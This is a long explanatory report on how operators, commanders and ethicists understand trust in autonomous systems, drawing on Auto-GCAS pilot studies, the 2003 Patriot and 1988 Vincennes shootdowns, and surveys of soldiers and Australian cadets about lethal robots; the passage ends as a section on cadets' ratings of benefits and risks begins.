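# How trust in autonomous systems differs between operators, commanders and ethicists

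## The three groups and what each means by trust

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out tasks without a person directing every step. They include autopilots, armed drones, missile defences and AI agents (programs that work through multi-step jobs with tools and accounts), and they differ greatly in how much they decide alone. Engineers and psychologists have studied people's trust in such systems since at least the 1980s, largely because pilots and plant operators kept switching off automation that worked and leaving it running when it had failed. Soldiers, philosophers and diplomats have since adopted the word, mostly in arguments about weapons, but they mean different things by it, so two people who disagree about whether to "trust" a drone may be answering different questions.

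### Who decides, who risks and who answers

An operator, such as a pilot, a member of a weapon crew or the user of an AI agent, uses or supervises a system directly. Operators constantly make small decisions, such as whether to follow a piece of advice and whether to leave the system on or take over. When the system fails, they are often the first to suffer. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the case of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

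A commander authorises other people to use a system and answers for the result. Subordinates and civilians face most of the physical danger, but the commander also risks a career. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, expects that leaders who lost a war after following a machine's recommendation could face anything from censure to removal from command. His evidence comes from officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the pool from which the US military draws its generals and admirals. Surveys usually use officers like these to represent commanders. Lushenko notes that they may have no say over whether their service adopts AI, but they have latitude over how it develops the technology and trains people to use it.

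Ethicists are scholars and advocates who argue about whether a use of autonomy is morally permissible. They neither operate the system nor order its use, and they may lose some reputation if they argue badly. They often speak for people who have no part in the decision, especially civilians beneath the drone. Alongside them is a policy community of officials, diplomats and analysts who write or negotiate the rules. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states pressed for a binding requirement of human judgment and control at talks in Geneva in March 2026, and that delegations split sharply. Officials also have their own reasons for wanting trust. According to *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), armed forces need their personnel to be willing to use the machines, the public to trust the forces, and allies to have confidence in one another's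 projects.

The three groups overlap. One contributor to the magazine Technology and Society, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), writes as both a former US Navy fighter pilot and a professor of robotics, and complains about activists' emotional rhetoric. Official US policy also divides responsibility less neatly than the labels do. The Department of Defense places the same duty on everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon, requiring them to act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

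### One drone, three answers

Suppose a drone identifies targets correctly 95 times in 100, and nobody disputes the figure.

An operator has watched a drone for months and follows its identifications, each of which has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong. The operator may trust the drone, or may just not have time to check.

A commander's order covers a whole unit, so the commander has to consider errors across many identifications. If the drone is right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 identifications is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, and in 200 identifications the commander should expect ten mistakes. A commander may still approve the drone because tired human crews do worse, but distrust it enough to expect a failure at a bad moment and forbid it to fire until a person approves.

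The ethicist objects that a machine should not make a lethal choice at all, or that no person could fairly answer for the five mistakes in every hundred when a machine made the choice. The ethicist accepts the 95 percent figure and would still object if it were 99.

More testing might win over the commander but not the ethicist, which is a practical way to tell their refusals apart. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, denied the Pentagon unrestricted access to the company's models, arguing that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, though he allowed that such weapons might prove critical to defence. He refused on the commander's grounds, since better reliability would remove his objection.

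Five terms keep these positions apart.

| Term | What it is | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude: the expectation that a system will do what one wants when its failure would hurt | What a person says they expect of it |
| Trustworthiness | A property of the system: whether it deserves that expectation | Tests under realistic conditions |
| Reliance | Behaviour: acting on the system's output or leaving it switched on | Records of use |
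| Support | Approval of the system's adoption, with or without trust in it | Votes, purchases, answers about approval |
| Willingness to delegate | Readiness to let it decide or act without approving each step | The permissions a person grants |

The 95 percent bears directly on trustworthiness only, and even there only if the battlefield resembles the test range.

### Three definitions from research

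Much of the research on trust in machines borrows from management studies. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". This willingness to be vulnerable distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and for that reason nobody risks bringing any. People also cooperate with colleagues they distrust when a strong manager stands ready to punish cheating. In this model, ability, benevolence and integrity earn trust. Mayer and colleagues had in mind a trusted party that appears to act of its own will, so their definition fits a colleague better than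 a drone.

Lee and See adapted the idea to machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will further one's aims when the outcome is uncertain and failure would hurt. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The process can fail at any step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but run out of time to engage it. Lee and See replace ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the system does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within that intent).

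They also gave the field its terms for trust that is too high or too low. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Trust above that level leads to misuse, as on the Royal Majesty, and trust below it leads to disuse, as when operators rejected automated controllers in paper mills. Trust can also be too coarse. If a drone performs well in open desert and poorly in a town, an operator who trusts it equally in both may be right about its average performance but trust it too little in the desert and too much in the town.

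Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* that Mayer and colleagues treat trust as an intention and Lee and See treat it as an attitude, so studies that start from different definitions are hard to compare.

Heather Roff and David Danks, who write on the ethics of autonomous weapons, doubt that either kind of expectation is enough if it rests on a track record alone. *Trust but Verify* (2018) distinguishes trust that depends only on judgements of reliability, which suits any artefact, from a deeper, interpersonal trust grounded in the other's values, beliefs and dispositions. Their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* call the first "thin" trust, which is knowing what the trusted party will do, and the second "thick" trust, which is knowing why. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, but they need thick trust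 in each other because training cannot rehearse every situation, and in unrehearsed ones they must rely on a comrade's reasons.

Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon adapts to new circumstances, so in war it will not be predictable enough for thin trust. Thick trust would require soldiers to understand the weapon's reasons, and it may have none that resemble human ones. Roff and Danks conclude that greater autonomy reduces trust, at least for near-future weapons and under present methods of training and procurement. They propose three remedies: specialist handlers, like those who work with military dogs; training the machine together with its whole unit; and a development process through which everyone comes to understand the weapon and its uses.

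This argument is conceptual and does not draw on measurements of soldiers. Its first step is the weakest, because a machine can choose its own actions and still have a stable error rate. Roff and Danks could reply that a rate of 95 in 100 describes cases like those already tested, and that they are worried about cases unlike any of those.

Researchers who study military users mostly use the thin sense of trust. In *Trust in AI*, a study of military command for the British think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that positive expectations of a system's behaviour may be enough for trust, regardless of its motives or lack of them. They acknowledge critics who think the word doesn't apply to anything without moral agency, and cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that nobody needs to trust an AI because people can be held to account for its failures. Lushenko also ties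 trust to expected performance and sets aside perceptions of legitimacy or rightful conduct. This is a reasonable choice for a survey, but it means that an officer who reports high trust has not answered the ethicist's question.

### Human in, on and off the loop

How much trust a system demands depends on what a person can still do once it is running. The usual scheme has three levels, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) sets out for weapons:

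- **In the loop:** the weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The primer's 2023 version offers the example of "fire and forget" missiles. A person picks the target and the missile does the rest, so the approval attaches to the target and not to each movement.
- **On the loop:** the weapon can select and engage targets itself, while an operator watches and can halt it.
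- **Off (or out of) the loop:** once someone has activated it, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

For an AI agent the same levels would mean that a person approves each action, supervises and can stop the agent, or does neither.

An operator in the loop can check before anything happens, and so needs little trust in the system if there is time to check. How much trust an operator on the loop needs depends on whether they can really supervise it. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, whom Lushenko quotes, says the conditions for this include adequate information about the target and the system, trained operators and the chance to intervene in time. Without these, an operator on the loop depends on the machine almost as much as one out of the loop.

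People use the labels loosely, even those who should know them. In 2021 a US colonel responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required the military to keep a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. He was wrong, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out, and the 2026 version of the primer confirms that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Lushenko uses "on the loop" for people who supervise an algorithm's recommendations, which is closer to what others would call in the loop. Survey answers about "human oversight" are ambiguous for the same reason. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) proposes describing human involvement through certification, authority, restriction and accountability, which shifts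 attention from the moment of firing to the decisions around it. Many ethicists and campaigners use another phrase, "meaningful human control".

### How researchers measure trust

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty measures in use. The most common was a scale that researchers had created for their own study, often with a single question about how far the respondent trusts the system. Ratings are quick to collect, but they interrupt the task or rely on memory, and they do not consistently match what people do. Stites and colleagues add that many questionnaires mix questions about attitude with questions about intention, so someone who thinks well of a system but would never use it can get a middling score.

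A conjoint experiment is a more elaborate kind of survey, in which researchers describe a system whose features vary at random and estimate how each feature affects the answers. Lushenko's officers read nine scenarios of a war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology, and after each one they rated their trust from strong distrust to strong trust. Nine features changed between scenarios, including precision, autonomy, civilian casualties and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 when precision was at its maximum and 0.59 when it was moderate. Because the other features varied at random, the gap of 0.11 is an estimate of the effect of precision alone.

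The design is good at isolating what changes an opinion, and it makes it harder for respondents to give the answer they think proper, but it provides much less evidence about conduct. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology, but his officers only gave ratings. The scenarios also included how many civilians had died and how far the system had contributed to the mission. A commander deciding beforehand doesn't have this information, and both classic definitions of trust require uncertainty.

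Observing how people use a system avoids relying on what they say they would do. Researchers can record whether people follow advice, hand over a task, double-check an answer or take back control, but they cannot tell from this record why people did so. Kohn and colleagues warn that busy operators may default to the machine because they have no attention to spare, and that people rely on themselves when the risk is high, whatever they think of the system. Counting how often people agree with the system also doesn't show whether they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice. An operator who accepts all 100 of the drone's identifications will be right 95 times without showing any ability to spot the other five. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore reviewed only experiments that measured whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect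 advice. Accepting incorrect advice is close to what other researchers call automation bias, and rejecting correct advice is close to what they call algorithm aversion. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used novices. This seriously limits how far the findings apply to pilots or weapon crews, since Lee and See cite an experiment in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did.

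Interviews can show why people trust a system, which the other methods leave out. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), researchers interviewed students and had them think aloud about answers from AI systems and human experts. The students trusted the experts more because they seemed more knowledgeable, but relied more on the AI because it was socially easier to approach. A rating scale alone would have ranked the experts first, while a usage log alone would have ranked the AI first. However, interviews cannot show how common a view is, and students seeking help are under very different pressures from a gun crew.

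Each of these methods needs people to question or watch, and researchers have rarely sampled ethicists. The earlier surveys that Lushenko reviews sampled citizens, soldiers and security analysts, while the ethicists in his article are authors he cites. A comparison between the groups therefore usually sets a survey average beside a published argument. The average comes from a definable sample and has a margin of error, but it combines officers who may have had quite different reasons. Ethicists who publish explain their reasons in full, but because they cared enough about the subject to write about it, they may be more opposed to autonomous weapons, or simply more emphatic, than ethicists in general. Researchers would have to question ethicists more widely to find out which.

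## Reliance: what pilots and weapon crews do with the systems they use

Pilots and weapon crews are easier to study than ethicists because their use of a system leaves traces, such as a switch left on, a target confirmed or a launch that nobody stopped. The fullest evidence comes from American fighter pilots who fly with software that can take control of the aircraft. Evidence about weapon crews is patchier, since most of it comes from inquiries into disasters, which describe a few minutes in detail but include very little about the uneventful years before and after.

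### Software that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, keeps a fighter from hitting the ground when its pilot fails to. Pilots fly sound aircraft into terrain when they lose track of which way is up or pass out during a hard manoeuvre. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, and the software can prevent 98 percent of them. If both figures are right, Auto-GCAS could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

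Earlier safeguards only warned the pilot. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and false alarms reduce trust in the device. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how Auto-GCAS acts without waiting for the pilot. When it detects an imminent collision, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control once the danger has passed. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move toward each other as a crash approaches, so the pilot can see when the software is about to act.

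The designers of Auto-GCAS required the software first to do no harm to pilot or aircraft, then to avoid interfering with the mission, and only then to prevent collisions with the ground. They put its main purpose last because pilots can switch the system off. A perfect version that half of pilots switched off out of annoyance would save about as many lives as one that worked half the time and stayed on.

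To avoid interfering with pilots unnecessarily, the developers had to find out when a recovery stops feeling premature. They had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when it felt right and then rate their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The software has to act within the "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots no longer find a recovery premature and the last moment at which a full-strength pull-up would clear the ground. Earlier designs had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide to urgency because a diving jet has much less time left than a level one at the same height.

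Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 minutes to an hour each. The pilots cared most about avoiding false alarms. They also valued the software's reliability, the chevrons and the pull-up, which matched their own training. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues report another pilot's view that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch such a system off. Test pilots are an unusual group, though. Unlike squadron pilots, those at Edwards had already seen for themselves how reliable the software was when they were interviewed.

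### How squadron pilots came to trust it

Pilots fiercely resisted Auto-GCAS during its development, which began in 1983 or earlier, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a talk by US military researchers. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force laboratory, says in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots did not much like the idea at first, but came to appreciate software that saved lives and seldom interfered.

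His team followed the change from 2015 to 2018, sampling about 500 F-16 pilots. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the three yearly rounds.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |
| Trust, as Lyons describes it | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |

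In the first year pilots knew little about the software, early errors had unsettled them, and both good and bad stories about it were circulating. Some units flew with it turned off. In the second year a video of the software rescuing a student pilot spread through the squadrons, and Lyons calls that rescue the tipping point. Pilots were also worried that year by a new kind of nuisance activation. By the third year they understood the nuisance problem and knew a fix was coming. The software was now part of their training, and a second rescue, of a student and an instructor, had "sealed the deal".

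Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) give a more favourable account of the first year in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, finding from interviews that pilots generally received the software well and trusted it appropriately. This is compatible with Lyons's "moderate at best", since moderate trust is a sensible response to a new system with early faults. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism and attributed faults to hardware. To the researchers' surprise, activations did not hurt the software's reputation. Pilots evidently distinguished justified interruptions from unjustified ones.

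Personal experience explains only part of the rise in trust. In the third year about two-thirds of pilots had still never had an activation, so their confidence must have come from the videos, colleagues' stories, training, and a function called PARS that lets a pilot trigger a recovery deliberately. Lyons's team also passed its findings to the engineers, who improved the software, so pilots in the last round were judging a better system than pilots in the first. Calibrated trust should rise when a system improves, but the improvement makes it difficult to say how far attitudes would have shifted if the software had stayed the same.

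The shrinking samples are another problem. If pilots who disliked Auto-GCAS were less likely to take part later, average trust would have risen without anyone changing their mind. I would be surprised if dropout explained the whole change, since surveys and interviews showed the same trend, but the size of the change is hard to judge because Lyons describes trust in words rather than scores. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analyzed survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots and found a strong relationship between how useful they thought the software was and how much they used it. Either could influence the other, since pilots who keep the software on have more chances to find it useful.

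The software has continued to be credited with rescues. The ASASI talk counted four, the Air Force laboratory's page lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin's page, *Auto GCAS*, lists 12 rescues and 13 pilots. These organisations have an interest in the software, but a pilot waking up in a climbing aircraft is unusually direct evidence that it works.

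High trust in Auto-GCAS also carries a risk. Pilots should leave the system on but fly as though they did not have it. Lyons and colleagues warned in 2015 that pilots might use the chevrons, which show how close they are to the ground, to fly more aggressively. Ho and colleagues also found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly. Lyons lists among the signs of acceptance that, by the third year, pilots were using the chevrons when strafing (diving to fire at a target on the ground). This may well make strafing safer, but it is also the kind of use that he and his colleagues had warned about.

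Too little reliance can be just as deadly. The ASASI talk cites the crash of a UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter as an example of reluctance to use automation. The crash killed seven US Marines and four members of the Louisiana National Guard.

### Patriot: two friendly aircraft in 2003

Auto-GCAS protects the pilot who relies on it, whereas a missile battery that misidentifies a target usually kills someone outside its crew, and the crew may not learn of the mistake until afterwards.

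The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of Patriot operators after the 2003 shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and identification is much harder. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley thinks the Army's pride in the results turned into complacency.

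In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both airmen. Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

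On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's control post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor searched for the missile but hit a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

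The two aircraft accounted for 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. A crew would not have predicted this rate from daily experience, because friendly aircraft passed Patriot batteries safely throughout the campaign and a crew could watch the system for weeks without seeing a serious mistake.

Most writers attribute the shootdowns to too much reliance. Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita make this case in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They say that Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic the default engagement mode, training built on rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from 1991 together taught crews to engage early and trust the system without question. They add that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode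 and a human in the loop confirmed the wrong target.

The inquiries support this reading but add other causes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy, and also criticised poor combat identification and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. In the Tornado case, a British defence minister cited a failure in the aircraft's identification equipment and inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology but lacked equipment that could have shown the Tornado was friendly (The Register, 2004). According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their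 ability to keep track of everything else in the air had deteriorated.

The Tornado case fits the diagnosis of over-reliance fairly well. The crew accepted a wrong classification and lacked the means, and perhaps the habit, to question it. I think the F-18 case fits less well. By then commanders trusted the system less, so the launchers were on standby. That safeguard depended on the tactical director knowing what the order to make ready would do. This human check failed because the director misunderstood the system, and more scepticism about the system's accuracy might not have helped.

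Hawley has a stake in the argument, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. The date also makes it hard to accuse him of hindsight, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. He disagrees with the Army board on one important point, its recommendation to reprimand the tactical director, who in its view had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls the reprimand unwarranted because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, went further than standby and took away their authority to fire even in self-defence.

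### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a Navy air-defence system with automatic functions much like Patriot's.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present the Vincennes shootdown as the opposite failure. In their account, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They connect the error to a Navy culture that favours human decisions, in which several sailors help identify each radar track even when the system could do it alone. Part of their evidence for this culture is a 1991 training manual, which warns that identification equipment may malfunction. But a manual from 1991 cannot show what the crew had learned by 1988, and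 the shootdown may have influenced its content.

The official findings confirm the error about altitude. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the crew's mistakes included believing that the airliner was descending, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The question of identity is less clear-cut. Aircraft answer radio queries with codes, some military and some civilian. Aegis detected the airliner's civilian code, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. But an operator had also picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport and wrongly matched it to the airliner taking off.

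The officer in charge of air defence accepted the match because Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both codes. He also had a sailor check the schedule of civilian flights. The sailor found none for that time, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. The captain then received a report that an F-14 had taken off.

The officer had the civilian code and an explanation for why it proved nothing, so the crew does not seem to have seen the right answer and refused it. Kahn and her co-authors are careful to write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The outcome can fairly be called under-reliance, since the crew did not use correct data, but we can infer little from it about what they thought of Aegis.

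The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, takes the opposite view of the same event, arguing that Aegis misidentified the airliner and that the crew trusted the system too much to object. The Navy's account contradicts the claim about Aegis, because a person made the mistaken match. The claim about the crew is partly right, because they did put too much faith in a code on a console, though the code was genuine and belonged to another aircraft.

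*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a third explanation for both disasters, that the armed forces buy and develop software badly. Its clearest example is another Patriot failure, in which the system tracked incoming missiles less precisely after running continuously for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. The Pentagon's response to the Vincennes inquiry lends this explanation some support. It promised to modify the Aegis displays and to give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. If a better display would have prevented the error, how much the crew trusted the system may have mattered less than what it showed them.

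No one on the Vincennes faced discipline. The memorandum approving the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) even directed that an administrative censure be withdrawn. Fifteen years later, the Army's board treated the Patriot officer more harshly, although fewer people had died.

Accidents like these can't show how readily crews accept or reject advice in general, because inquiries begin only when something has gone badly wrong. Measuring that requires an experiment in which researchers control whether the advice is correct, such as the one Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran with West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026).

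### Soldiers with armed robots

The US Army has tried to study trust before disasters happen. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Live-drop demonstration | 10 | Handled and watched four drone systems |
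| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Mock battles | 18 | Operated systems in platoon and company exercises over three weeks |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning tools in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or worked with an armed four-legged robot (6) |

The researchers wanted a questionnaire for soldiers because the usual ones rely on civilians or on young service members with little field experience. Their questionnaire asked soldiers to choose between an AI system and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering a flank or avoiding friendly fire. They also attached recorders and body cameras to soldiers and followed one exercise for a month, from before the training to the end of the mock battles.

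The paper does not report whether the soldiers trusted the weapons, because the analysis was still under way. The researchers' most useful conclusion is that this version of the questionnaire may not measure trust clearly. They found four underlying factors in the answers: whether the device follows the plan and works, whether it is negligent or dangerous, how it compares with a soldier, and a fourth that made little sense, since it counted against trust although its questions were positive about trust. They partly blame questions that were confusing or asked two things at once. If specialists with access to soldiers and real weapons have this much trouble measuring trust, one-line survey questions about trusting military AI deserve some suspicion.

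The researchers planned to give three groups of soldiers drones that performed with different degrees of success, but the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers working with it managed to align its weapon and complete a round of practice. Soldiers who come away wary from such an event may be judging the equipment's reliability accurately.

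### Pilots and aircraft that fly themselves

Auto-GCAS takes over for a few seconds, and most pilots go years without needing it. An AI system that flies the aircraft, or a drone that fights alongside it, demands attention all the time. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes this problem in a fighter whose autopilot handles the manoeuvring. The pilot can manage the rest of the battle but must still check that the autopilot is flying safely, and each task takes attention from the other. Patriot crews also had to stay attentive, but with little to do most of the time. The general who asked for Hawley's study described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

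Pilots appear able to judge machines individually when they can watch them perform. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. The unreliable drone added to the pilots' mental workload, but Lyons, one of the researchers, said the team found no evidence that bad experiences with one drone worsened pilots' views of the others. He cautioned that this was a single study and needed repeating. The result is encouraging for commanders who plan to mix drones of different quality, since one bad drone might not make pilots distrust the whole group.

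Operators with a heavy workload may default to a machine whether or not they trust it. For example, a pilot flying with a drone on each wing and an enemy ahead may let a drone carry on despite distrusting it.

### Airline cockpits

Airline pilots have used automation for longer than any weapon crew, and manufacturers differ on how much authority pilots should have over it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast Airbus, whose software sets hard limits that pilots cannot exceed, with Boeing, whose pilots can override the limits if they insist. Both companies' aircraft are very safe, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either approach.

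Accidents have happened when pilots did not know what the automation was doing. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to keep it stable, and did not explain the change well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Those pilots had barely heard of the software, so they could hardly have trusted or distrusted it. On Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then stalled the aircraft while many alerts were sounding. Some analysts feared that pilots who seldom fly by hand lose the skill, and so are least prepared when the automation stops working.

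Pilots' unions oppose proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots. A lone pilot would have nobody to share the work with after a failure like the one on Flight 447. Supporters of the proposals can reply that Flight 447 crashed with more than one pilot on board. The accident shows how badly a sudden handover to the crew can go, but it does not settle how many pilots an airliner should have.

### Experience, jobs and volunteers

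Airline pilots who object to smaller crews know what a second pilot does, and they also have jobs to lose. That does not make them wrong, but it makes their answers hard to read as a judgment of the technology alone. Fighter pilots fiercely resisted the Auto-GCAS software although it threatened nobody's job, so dislike of losing control can produce strong opposition by itself. Job interest also does little to explain why forward air controllers, who direct strikes from the ground, prefer crewed aircraft. When software really could replace the pilot, both fear for jobs and dislike of losing control may play a part. To separate them, a survey would have to ask people whose jobs are safe as well as those whose jobs are not.

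Who takes part in these studies matters as much. The 15 test pilots had helped to prove the software they were judging, and the ten soldiers at the Army's live-drop demonstration had extensive experience with autonomous systems. Researchers can interview the pilots Auto-GCAS saved, but not any it failed to save. The accident cases are skewed in the other direction, because they show crews only when something went badly wrong. Many of the researchers also work for the armed forces that want the technology, although Hawley's criticism of the Army shows that such researchers can still be critical.

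Operators do not always choose how much to rely on a system. In the first year of the Auto-GCAS study, policies varied and some units flew with the software off. Written guidance for Patriot crews made automatic mode the default. In either case, a record of use would partly measure a commander's decision. A pilot in a unit that kept Auto-GCAS off, for example, might have trusted it completely.

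## Willingness to serve beside machines or depend on them

The F-16 pilots who came to trust Auto-GCAS had years of flying, rescue videos and talk within the squadron to go on. Soldiers often have to accept a machine without any such evidence. A lieutenant may learn that an armed robot will join the platoon next month, or a unit under fire may find that the only aircraft overhead is a drone it has never worked with. Willingness to risk one's life or unit on a machine before using it is separate from reliance, because there is no behaviour to record yet. Researchers therefore have to ask people whether they would accept the machine, and the answers depend heavily on whom they ask and what danger they describe.

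### Four robots and 800 Australian cadets

In early 2019, more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy answered questions about deploying on a combat mission in a team that included robots. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, believed this was the largest survey of serving military personnel on the subject at the time. Almost all the cadets were between 18 and 24 and still preparing for their first command. They considered four "potentially lethal robots", each more independent than the last.

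| What the robot can do | What the cadets answered |
|---|---|
| Nothing by itself: an operator controls every function | About 94% willing or somewhat willing |
| Some preprogrammed functions by itself, under an operator's control | About 87% willing or somewhat willing |
| Decide how to use force within a set area, as programmed, without direct oversight | 51.7% willing or somewhat willing, including 15.8% fully willing |
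| Set itself tasks and complete them anywhere without human input, learning from mistakes | 13.2% fully willing; about 47% unwilling or somewhat unwilling |

(The first two figures are what remains after subtracting the unwilling and the undecided.)

Willingness fell by about 35 points between the second robot and the third, the first that may use force without direct oversight. The fourth robot put off more cadets, but unlike the third, it has no boundary, chooses its own tasks and learns. A cadet might have accepted a robot that learned inside a fenced area, or one that roamed widely but did not learn. The survey cannot separate the effects of these differences, but a conjoint experiment could.

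Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority would refuse to deploy with the fourth robot, but their breakdown by service makes this doubtful. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9 percent in the Navy, 48.2 percent in the Army and 50 percent in the Air Force, or about 47 percent overall when weighted by the size of each service. There is a majority only if the undecided are counted as refusing, or if the service figures leave out the mildly unwilling. A safer conclusion is that the cadets were split and few were keen.

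At the other end of the scale, 27 of more than 800 cadets were reluctant to deploy even with a robot that an operator controlled completely. Galliott and Wyatt blame the wording, since Australian forces already use comparable equipment, such as remotely operated gun turrets on armoured vehicles, and it is hard to imagine a cadet refusing to ride with one. The word "robot" may frighten people, but one would also expect about this many cadets to misread the question or be reluctant to deploy with anyone.

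The cadets also rated ten possible benefits and thirteen possible risks.

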